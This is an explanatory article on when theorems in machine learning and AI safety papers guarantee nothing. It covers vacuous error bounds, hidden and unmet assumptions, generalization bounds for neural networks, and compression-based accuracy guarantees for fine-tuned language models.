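# When theorems in machine learning and AI safety papers guarantee nothing: vacuous bounds, hidden assumptions and how to find them

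## What a theorem promises, and four ways it can promise nothing

Researchers in machine learning and AI safety often support their claims with theorems. A theorem may state that a program will make few mistakes on new data, that a training method will settle on a good solution, or that an AI agent is unlikely to cause harm. Such results are called guarantees.

A guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion holds". The definitions fix what the words and symbols mean, the assumptions describe the situations the theorem covers, and the conclusion is what the theorem guarantees in those situations. A correct proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. It doesn't show that a real system meets the assumptions or that the conclusion is worth having. A theorem can therefore be correct and still guarantee nothing about the system its paper discusses.

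### The test-set bound

A very small guarantee shows how this happens. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with and without a cat. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new input. Nobody can observe this number, because it concerns inputs that have not yet arrived. People can observe the share of mistakes the classifier makes on examples whose correct labels they already know. This share is called the training error when the classifier learned from those examples, and the test error when the developers kept them aside.

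The training error is a poor guide to the true error. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example it has stored. Each stored example is most similar to itself, so the training error is normally zero, whatever the true error is. The test error is more informative, and a theorem quantifies how much more.

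The theorem needs test examples that are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short: each one comes from the same probability distribution, and no draw influences another. Drawing names from a hat, and putting each name back before the next draw, gives an i.i.d. sample of names. New inputs have to come from that same distribution. The theorem also needs a failure probability δ, which the user picks in advance; 1 − δ is the confidence level. Fix a classifier, then test it on n fresh i.i.d. examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

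true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where ln is the natural logarithm.

To prove the bound, we score each test example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Since the classifier was already fixed, the scores behave like independent flips of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability equal to the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the average of n such flips falls short of the true error by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the added term in the bound.

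At δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the added term is about 0.012. A classifier that makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 test examples has a test error of 3%, so the bound puts its true error at no more than about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Four times as many examples would halve the added term. The 95% refers to the sampling, because the true error is fixed and only the test error varies from sample to sample. The bound will fail for at most one sample in twenty. Seldin notes that a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row, and no formula can correct for a sample like that.

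### Four failures

With a single test example (n = 1), the added term is 1.22. If the classifier gets that example right, the theorem guarantees a true error of at most 122%. The proof is still valid, but the bound rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 100%. A bound that is no better than what people know without it is called vacuous. Some published bounds for neural networks are vacuous by a much larger margin.

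A bound has to beat a baseline, and the worst possible value is only the most lenient choice. When two categories are equally common, flipping a coin gives an error of 50%. At δ = 0.05, the bound falls below that only with six or more test examples, even if the classifier labels all of them correctly. The way a paper reports its numbers can also make vacuity harder to see. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) includes a bound that covers all linear classifiers at once. With ten input features, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, its added term is about 1.94. The paper caps the reported value at one, which is a reasonable convention, but a reported bound of exactly 100% may therefore come from a computed value far above one.

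Suppose n is still 10,000, but somebody chooses the test examples by hand. The classifier mislabels 30% of the photographs that users send in, mostly dark and blurred ones, and the tester picks 10,000 sharp ones that the classifier labels correctly. The test error is zero and the formula gives a bound of 1.2%. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply, because the examples are not an i.i.d. sample of what users send. This is an unrealised assumption, a stated condition that the system does not meet, or is not known to meet. An assumption can also fail without bad faith. Ten thousand copies of one randomly drawn photograph each have the right distribution, but they are not independent, and they carry no more information than a single test example, for which the added term is 1.22. Seldin also describes how feedback can break an assumption. A program may predict network congestion accurately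 from past data until operators use its predictions to reroute traffic, which changes the congestion.

A third failure is that the theorem bounds an undefined quantity. Suppose the theorem used "harm" instead of "error", so that with 95% confidence, true harm is at most the harm seen in testing plus 0.012. Error was defined by a scoring rule, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but harm has no such rule. Without one, nobody can compute the harm seen in testing, and true harm is an average of scores that do not exist. An expression may also be undefined for purely mathematical reasons, such as when an integral does not exist. The proof software Lean then assigns it a default value, usually 0.

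Supplying the missing definition can change how useful the guarantee is. In one of Seldin's examples, a fire alarm that misses a fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. The theorem covers scores between 0 and 1, so these costs have to be divided by 3,000,000 first. Converted back into money, the added term, which looked small at 0.012, becomes roughly 36,700 kroner per prediction. An alarm that always predicts fire never costs more than 2,000 kroner per prediction, so the bound from a test on 10,000 examples is vacuous by comparison. It would take about 3.4 million examples to bring the added term down to 2,000 kroner. The result also depends on the owner, since a house worth 10,000,000 kroner has a different table of costs.

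The last failure is the trivial restatement, a theorem whose conclusion follows at once from how its terms were defined. For example, a paper could define a classifier as "safe" if its test error is at most 5%, then prove that every classifier that passes the test, with the pass mark set at 5%, is safe. This theorem is true with certainty for any number of examples, even ones chosen by hand. A reader can detect a trivial restatement by replacing each defined term with its definition. Here the theorem becomes "Every classifier with a test error of at most 5% has a test error of at most 5%", which no longer sounds like a result about safety. The original bound passes this check because true error and test error are different numbers, and it takes an argument to connect them.

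### Missing, unmet and contradictory assumptions

A reader can compare an unrealised assumption with the system because the theorem states it. A hidden assumption is one that the proof uses but the theorem does not state, and without it the theorem as written may be false.

The test-set bound is false without the requirement that the classifier be fixed before the examples are drawn. Seldin describes a program that predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose there are 20,000 students, and the program memorises the birthdays in a random sample of 10,000 and guesses the rest. It makes no mistakes on the sample, so without the requirement, the theorem would imply a true error of at most 1.2%. But at least half of the students are outside the sample, and the program is wrong about half of those on average, so its expected true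 error is at least 25%. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces the mistake to the coin-flipping step of the proof. Holding a trained classifier fixed also means holding fixed the examples that produced it, so the expected average score is the training error, but the proof needs it to be the true error.

Such a condition can get lost without anyone making a mistake. In Seldin's textbook, the formal statement of the bound mentions the range of the scores and a single classifier. The i.i.d. requirement appears a few pages earlier as an assumption for the whole chapter, with a warning that the results are not valid without it. This is a normal way to avoid repetition, but a reader who copies only the theorem loses the assumption. Statisticians also leave conditions out of theorems by using phrases such as "under regularity conditions". Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory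 in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, finds that the usual problem with such phrases is that readers can no longer work out which condition supports which step, not that the phrases introduce an error.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose a version of the test-set bound assumes 10,000 distinct test inputs from a pool of 5,000. Each condition is plausible alone, but no test set can satisfy them together. A theorem with such assumptions is vacuously true, meaning it is true only because it never applies to anything. It could conclude that the true error is zero, or anything else, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

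To find a hidden assumption, a reader has to go through the proof and ask what each step requires. A reader can find an unrealised assumption only by comparing it with the world, for instance by checking records of how the developers collected their test data. To test whether assumptions contradict each other, a reader can look for one example, however artificial, that meets all of them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found both missing and contradictory conditions in an audit of five widely used collections of problems written for computer checking, so readers still need to check the assumptions when software has checked the proof.

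### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof. The user writes a formal statement of the theorem, and then its proof, in a programming language that gives every symbol an exact meaning. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Users don't have to trust the rest of the software, or any AI model that helped write the proof, because the kernel rejects invalid steps wherever they come from. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean then treats the gap as filled and issues a warning. A command that lists everything a theorem depends on will reveal the placeholder,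 even in an earlier result (The Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*). The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, the developers fixed one that a malicious program could have used to get any statement accepted (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026).

Acceptance establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It does not establish fidelity, which is the agreement between the formal statement and the informal claim it is meant to express. If someone mistakenly defined "true error" as 0 for every classifier, the kernel would accept a trivial proof of the test-set bound, but the result would not bound any classifier's real error. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) raises the same worry about a faulty definition of integer multiplication. Sometimes the main theorem is missing from the code altogether. In October 2026 OpenAI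 released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), though some of it proves intermediate results. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees accepted Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it proves the main result.

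### Why people prove theorems about ideal conditions

Few people who use the test-set bound believe that their data are perfectly i.i.d. Seldin remarks that a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal may do far worse on Twitter, but makes the assumption anyway. Any guarantee about new inputs needs some link between them and the tested ones. If future inputs can be anything, a classifier with a perfect test record could be wrong about every one of them, and the only bound left on its error rate is 100%.

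People can sometimes make an assumption true by design. A bank with a million archived transactions can draw 10,000 of them at random to test a fraud detector that it built without them. The guarantee then holds for the whole archive, and the only remaining doubt is whether it also holds for next year's transactions.

Assuming ideal conditions also helps show which quantities matter. Suppose a team tries 1,000 classifiers on the same test set and keeps the best one. The choice of classifier now depends on the test examples, so the original theorem no longer covers it. A slightly larger bound, with ln(1000/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), does cover it. For 10,000 examples, the added term rises from 0.012 to 0.022. Even teams whose data are only roughly i.i.d. can learn from this that reusing a test set loosens the bound, and that the bound loosens slowly as they try more classifiers.

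A formula can be useful outside its assumptions if someone checks that it works there. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* applies the test-set formula to the same data that trained the classifier, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The paper acknowledges this, treats the result as a diagnostic for comparison, and measures in simulations how often the bound holds. Theorists also start from the ideal case and then weaken its assumptions. In online learning, where a program keeps adjusting as new data arrive, some theorems hold even when an opponent chooses the data. They give a weaker guarantee, that the program will do nearly as well as whichever rule from a limited set turns out best in hindsight.

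A proof does not justify stating the theorem's conclusion without its assumptions. "The true error is at most 4.2%" is a claim about a particular classifier and the people who will use it. Anyone who makes this claim must defend the i.i.d. assumption with evidence about where the test examples came from, which the proof does not contain.

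## Error bounds for neural networks that exceed 100%

The test-set bound needs labelled examples that were not used in training. Theorists have long wanted a bound that uses only the training data, because developers could then train on every example they have. Such a bound might also explain why a trained network works on new data, which a test score cannot do. A generalization bound limits how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on the training data. Proving one is difficult because the classifier depends on the training examples, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly, as with the program that memorised birthdays.

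### One bound for every possible classifier

The oldest way around this is to prove a bound for all the classifiers that training could have produced, then apply it to the one that training did produce. The bound for a team that tries 1,000 classifiers on one test set works the same way.

Let H be a finite set of classifiers, |H| their number, and m the number of i.i.d. training examples. For any one classifier picked in advance, the training error falls short of the true error by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that this happens to any classifier in H is at most |H|e^(−2mε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

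true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

The bound covers every function in H at once, so it holds no matter how training selects one. Theorists call this kind of result uniform convergence.

Training a neural network sets the adjustable numbers, called weights, that it uses to compute its answers. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits of weights, so it can be at most 2^32,000,000 different classifiers, and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(22.2 million / 120,000), or about 13.6. Even if the network labels every training image correctly, the theorem guarantees only that its true error is at most 1,360%. It would take 11 million images to bring the added term down to 1, and over a billion to bring it down to 0.1. With 60,000 images, the bound drops below 100% only for networks with fewer than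 about 5,400 weights. Some computed bounds still exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) lists one of 197.7% for a language-model prompt.

Counting classifiers is crude, because many settings of the weights behave identically. An alternative is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs to which a class of classifiers can give every possible combination of labels. Uniform convergence holds for every data distribution exactly when this number is finite (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). But even a finite VC dimension can be too large for a useful bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*) point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so the bound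 is vacuous unless there are at least as many examples as weights. They trained on 55,000 images of 784 pixels each. With images of that size, a first layer of only 72 units has 56,448 weights, which is more than the number of examples.

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a class of classifiers is on the actual training inputs. Each round labels the inputs by coin flips and finds the classifier in the class that best matches those labels. The score is the average quality of the match over many rounds, and a score of 1 means that the class can match any sequence of flips. For two categories, the standard bound adds this score to the training error, so a class that can fit any labels gets an error bound of at least 100%. Experiments can test whether real networks are that flexible.

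### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, using first the true labels and then random ones, with the same settings. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted 100% of the true training labels and classified 85.75% of the test photographs correctly. It also fitted 100% of the random labels, but then scored only 9.78% on the test set, where guessing would score 10%. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

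The two CIFAR10 runs used the same network, photographs and training method, but one used the correct labels and the other used random ones. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with the correct labels and 90 with the random ones. If a generalization bound's added term depends only on what the two runs shared, it has the same value for both, and that value must be about 90 points or more for the bound to be valid for the random labels. Such a bound can't show that the network trained on the correct labels will do well on new data. An explanation of why networks work on new data must therefore depend on the labels in some way.

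The experiment also ruled out two ways of saving the older bounds. The first was to argue that, although a network could represent almost anything, training reaches only a small, simple subset. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that random labels refute this, because training did reach the classifiers that memorise. The second was algorithmic stability, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* calls probably the only other widely used route to generalization bounds.

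*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defines the most common version of stability as a limit on how much the loss on any input can change when one training example is removed, whatever the training set. The limit must also hold for randomly labelled training sets, so, as Zhang and colleagues observe, this kind of stability cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

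The classical theorems are still true. They guarantee a small gap between training and test error for simple classes of classifiers, and a class of networks that can memorise random labels isn't simple.

### A bound below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound that does depend on the labels. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which charges a trained model for how far it departs from a prior distribution fixed before anyone saw the data. Let P be that prior, a probability distribution over settings of the weights. Let Q be any other distribution over the weights, which may depend on the data. A randomized network draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction, and its error is the average over those draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

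kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1)

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over draws from Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It is zero when Q and P are the same. The small kl is the same quantity for two biased coins whose probabilities are the two error rates. A looser form is easier to read:

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

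Here KL(Q‖P) replaces ln|H|. If P spreads its probability evenly over a finite class and Q puts all of its probability on one classifier, KL(Q‖P) equals ln|H| and the bound is almost the same as the union bound. KL(Q‖P) can be much smaller if Q is spread out. A weight that can vary widely without causing mistakes adds almost nothing to it, while a weight that needs an exact value adds a lot.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the task reduced to telling 0–4 from 5–9. It went as follows:

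1. Train a network in the ordinary way, by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training error.
2. Turn it into a randomized network by giving each weight a bell curve centred on its trained value.
3. Centre the prior on the random weights that the network had before training. These don't depend on the data, so the theorem allows it.
4. Adjust the centres and widths of the bell curves by gradient descent, with a smooth version of the bound itself as the quantity to minimise.
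5. Estimate the randomized network's training error from 150,000 draws of the weights, and compute the final bound with an allowance for the sampling error.

The bounds hold with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomized network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | true | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
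| 1 of 1,200 units | true | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 units | true | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 units | true | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | true | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 units | true | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600 units | random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

For the network in the top row, KL(Q‖P) is 5,144, whereas the union bound would use an ln|H| of about 10.4 million for the same number of 32-bit weights. All six bounds for true labels are below 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. The bound for random labels is vacuous, as it should be, because there is no pattern to learn.

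The bounds are still five to six times the measured error of the randomized networks, and they do not cover the original trained networks in the fourth column. An average error of at most 16.1% over many draws of the weights is compatible with any error for one particular setting, including the trained one, so 16.1% is not a proven guarantee for the original network. The paper states this limitation and has "(Stochastic)" in its title.

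### Where uniform convergence fails

Other researchers kept the original network and tried to narrow the class of networks that the bound covers, for example to those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, but two published bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and multiply the bounds by nearly 5. The bounds scaled better with m when training used larger batches of images.

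They then proved that in some cases no shrinking of the class can help. In their main example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label, +1 or −1, and far more that contain only noise. The classifier's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. Gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero and sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

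With the paper's constants, the informative coordinates move every input's score by 4 in the correct direction. A training example's own noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of it. The weights contain no copy of a new input's noise, so that noise adds almost nothing, and the classifier gets nearly all new inputs right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example while keeping the labels gives each example a score of about 4 − 32 = −28 in the correct direction, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

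The reversed data set is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the class on all data sets except a fraction δ. Excluding one data set from each such pair would exclude half of them, but the theorem assumes that δ is at most a quarter. So in some remaining pair, the classifier trained on one data set has a true error of at most ε but an error of 100% on the other data set. The bound on the difference between these errors is therefore at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only the accurate classifiers that gradient descent produces. For an artificial task with two concentric spheres, Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a data set that a trained neural network with 100,000 hidden units misclassified completely.

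Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. A guarantee only needs to exclude data that make the classifier look better than it is, but the reversed data make it look worse. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques are two-sided and that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. They do not rule out uniform convergence for training that explicitly penalises large weights, and they only conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave like their examples.

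A particular algorithm can do well on a particular distribution without uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning, because the theorem is about whether a problem is learnable in general.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails when applied directly to such classifiers, and prove a similar failure for linear regression. They defend it by applying it instead to a surrogate, a second predictor that resembles the first. The expected gap of the original equals the sum of three expected differences: the original's true error minus the surrogate's, the surrogate's own gap, and the surrogate's training error minus the original's. Uniform convergence can bound the surrogate's gap, but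 the other two differences need other arguments. In the regression example, the surrogate is the predictor that the same learning method would have produced from labels without noise. Only a theorist who has specified the noise can construct it, so this approach helps to explain good performance but doesn't give a numerical bound for a real network. Alexander Tsigler also found a hidden assumption in the paper. A technical lemma lacked a hypothesis, which made a later theorem wrong as stated, and Negrea and colleagues corrected this by adopting a slightly stronger condition.

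### No bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula using only the training set and the trained classifier can closely estimate the true error for every network and every data distribution, if the class of classifiers is flexible enough relative to the amount of data. When the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, any such estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in a large share of cases.

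The birthday program shows why. Its table of birthdays agrees with the whole sample. If somebody copied the table from the university's records, its true error is 0. If the program guessed the half of the entries outside the sample, its true error is about 25%. The table and the sample can be identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only those two must give the same answer, and that answer is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases.

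A formula may do better if it also accounts for the training algorithm, since some algorithms never guess. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for certain rich classes, if an algorithm learns one suitable part of the class well, no estimate of its error can be accurate across the whole class. In one example with 11 possible labels, no estimate comes within about 45 percentage points of the true error with probability above 0.6. Choosing between the two possible error rates by coin flip would be right with probability 0.5.

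These theorems rule out a formula that is accurate everywhere without further assumptions, but they allow good bounds for a particular network on a particular task, like those for MNIST. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state which distributions or algorithms their bounds are meant for, and acknowledge disagreement about how many published bounds the results cover. The theorems don't apply to the test-set bound because it uses additional data, though Gastpar and colleagues regard it as a measurement that gives little insight into why a network works.

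### Certifying a network through a second model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a surrogate to get a number for the network as trained, without randomizing or compressing it. They call this network the target. If the target mislabels an input, then either the surrogate mislabels it too or the two models give different labels. Therefore

true error of target ≤ true error of surrogate + true rate of disagreement

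An existing generalization bound limits the error of the surrogate, which can be chosen to suit such a bound. Measuring how often the network and the surrogate disagree requires no correct labels, only running both on the same inputs and counting the differences. A test-set bound, applied to disagreements instead of mistakes, then limits the true disagreement rate.

With 99% confidence, the best version of the new method gave a bound of 1.79% on MNIST, for a target with a test error of 0.50%. On CIFAR10 the bound was 17.36% and the test error 5.84%. With a PAC-Bayes surrogate, the method gave bounds of 4.83% on MNIST and 28.13% on CIFAR10. For the same targets, a bound based on the size of the weights was about 3 × 10^8 percent on MNIST and 4 × 10^21 percent on CIFAR10.

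The method assumes nothing about how the target works or was trained, but the unlabelled inputs must be an i.i.d. sample from the distribution on which people will use the target, and the target must not have trained on them. The surrogate's bound has its own conditions. The tightest result uses a surrogate network trained on a random part of the training data, with a test-set bound computed on the rest, so it still depends on labelled examples held out from the surrogate's training.

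If labels for the held-out inputs are available, testing the target directly gives a better bound. For a classifier that misclassifies 0.5% of about 11,000 held-out images, an exact test-set bound on the error rate at 99% confidence is roughly 0.7%. The surrogate method is useful when new inputs are plentiful but labeling them is expensive. Bazinet and colleagues add that a good surrogate for a very complex model can be hard to find.

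## A 2026 accuracy guarantee for a fine-tuned language model

Developers rarely train a language model from scratch for a new task. They usually fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. If the base model does not depend on those examples, a generalization bound only has to account for the change made by fine-tuning, called the update. The update can be far smaller than the model.

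*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives accuracy guarantees in this way for a model with four billion weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to a prompt, a program checks each answer, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task, it runs tests on the code. Each guarantee is a lower limit on accuracy, so here a bound is vacuous when it is too low.

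### Charging for an update by its length

The union bound gives every classifier in a finite class an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares can also be unequal. If a code writes each possible update h as a string of C(h) bits, h can get a share of about δ × 2^(−C(h)). These shares add up to at most δ if no string in the code is the beginning of another. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each update with its own share replaces the union bound's ln|H| with C(h) ln 2, so updates with shorter codes get tighter bounds. All the bounds hold at once, so the guarantee covers whichever update training picks. This is a compression bound, a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior favours short descriptions.

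In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) published the first generalization bounds that beat random guessing for language models. They measured loss in bits per token (a word or part of a word), where the loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. Random guessing, which spreads the probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, has a loss of 15.62 bits. They trained a GPT-2 model in a highly compressible form and obtained a bound of 12.12 bits. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 model wrote well and had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, too high to guarantee that it would do better than random guessing.

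A language model draws each token at random, so its score depends on the draws as well as on the prompts, and the probabilities of the draws depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues move this randomness outside the model with the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution and add it to the model's score for that token, then output the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is now a deterministic function of the prompt, the random numbers and the update, and the random numbers have the same distribution for every update, so one bound can cover all updates.

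Let m be the number of i.i.d. training prompts and n the number of answers that the model writes to each. Score an answer 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update h satisfies

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √( (C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

The measured accuracy is the share of passes among all mn answers to the training prompts. The term 2 ln C(h) accounts for encoding the string's length, which tells a decoder where the string ends. In the factor in front, the 1 accounts for generalizing from the training prompts to new ones, and 1/√n accounts for random variation in the answers. If the reward has a range other than 0 to 1, the whole penalty scales with the width of that range.

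Generating 64 answers to each of several hundred thousand prompts takes a lot of compute. A corollary lets Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts instead. This adds a penalty of √(ln(3/δ) / (2 × 4,096)), or 2.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The corollary also changes ln(2/δ) to ln(3/δ) and requires that the choice of update not depend on which prompts are drawn.

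### Fitting an update into a kilobyte

The theorem depends on the size of the final update, however training found it. Zhu and colleagues exploit this by learning with a large update and then copying the result into a small one:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning. The base model is Qwen3.5-4B, and the teacher's update is a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one.
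2. Let a student, which starts from the same base model, write its own answers, and train it to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. This gives the student much more feedback than one pass or fail per answer.
3. Restrict the student to a TinyLoRA update, which has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network. The numbers scale random matrices that a public seed generates, so the matrices add nothing to C(h).
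4. Round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values (quantization), and compress the resulting list.

The compressed updates are between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long. The programming and general-knowledge updates are the shortest, because over 80% of their numbers round to the same value near zero. The table shows the penalties, in percentage points, that the corollary gives for the published sizes with n = 64 and δ = 0.05.

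| Domain | Prompts | Update, bits | Penalty for new prompts | Penalty for random answers | Penalty for measuring on 4,096 prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

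These totals match the paper's statement that the bounds lie 6–11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The bounds are also 9–51 points above the base model's accuracy, a demanding baseline. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a bound above that baseline shows that fine-tuning improved performance on new prompts.

The margin over the base model may partly reflect formatting. A general-knowledge answer counts only if it appears inside a particular marker, and a database query counts only inside particular tags, so the base model gets no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. A base model given a few correctly formatted examples would be a stricter baseline.

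Two details of the calculation also need attention, though neither makes a bound vacuous. The paper tries ten numbers of quantization levels, reports the tightest bound and adds 4 bits to C(h) for the choice. If the same 4,096 prompts were used for all ten comparisons, the chosen update depends on those prompts, and the corollary doesn't apply to such an update. Extending the measurement penalty to all ten candidates would fix this and lower the bound by about 0.6 points. An appendix also bounds the reward used in database training, which runs from −1 to 1, and reports a bound of 0.56 for a student that scores 0.64. A range of 2 doubles every penalty, so the formula with the reported settings gives a penalty of about 0.12 and a bound of 0.52, which is still well above the base model's score of 0.04.

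### Working the theorem backwards

We can also choose the penalty first and work out how large the update may be. For a penalty of 7.5 points on new maths prompts, the quantity inside the square root must be 0.075², or 0.005625. Multiplying by 2m, with m = 456,285, gives about 5,133 for the numerator. The two small logarithmic terms take up about 22 of that, and dividing the rest by ln 2 leaves roughly 7,400 bits. Everything the student learned in fine-tuning has to fit into those 925 or so bytes, about the length of a paragraph of plain text.

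With all three penalties included, the bound for a perfect training score stays above zero only if the update takes less than about a million bits. An ordinary adapter is far too large for this. Adapters for models of this size can have tens of millions of weights, and even 10 million weights at one bit each give a penalty of about 276 points. A model that answered every training prompt correctly would then be guaranteed an accuracy of at least −176%. Zhu and colleagues found that even the smallest standard LoRA adapter for the 4-billion-weight model gave vacuous bounds at every level of quantization. The students' updates are on average 14,796 times smaller than the teachers'.

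*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) reports the same contrast in models that label other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. On a collection of about 300,000 examples, ordinary LoRA updates took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and the bound on the error rate was 100%. The most compact updates lowered the bound to between 16.9% and 22.6%, while the measured error rose by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. One of these updates, for a model with 8 billion weights, takes 80 bits.

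### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound applies to the student, but a developer would often prefer to deploy the teacher. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the other 3–16%. The bound is also an average over prompts and answers, so it can hold even if the student always fails on some kinds of problem.

Zhu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only prompts from the training distribution. That distribution is hard to identify because the training sets are entire public collections, not random samples from a larger archive. For example, the 2,544,390 questions in the database collection concern only 16,583 databases, about 153 questions each, and questions about the same database share its tables. A user with a new database needs a guarantee that holds across databases. If each database counted as a single independent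 draw, m would be 16,583, and the penalty for new prompts would rise from 3.3 points to about 41.

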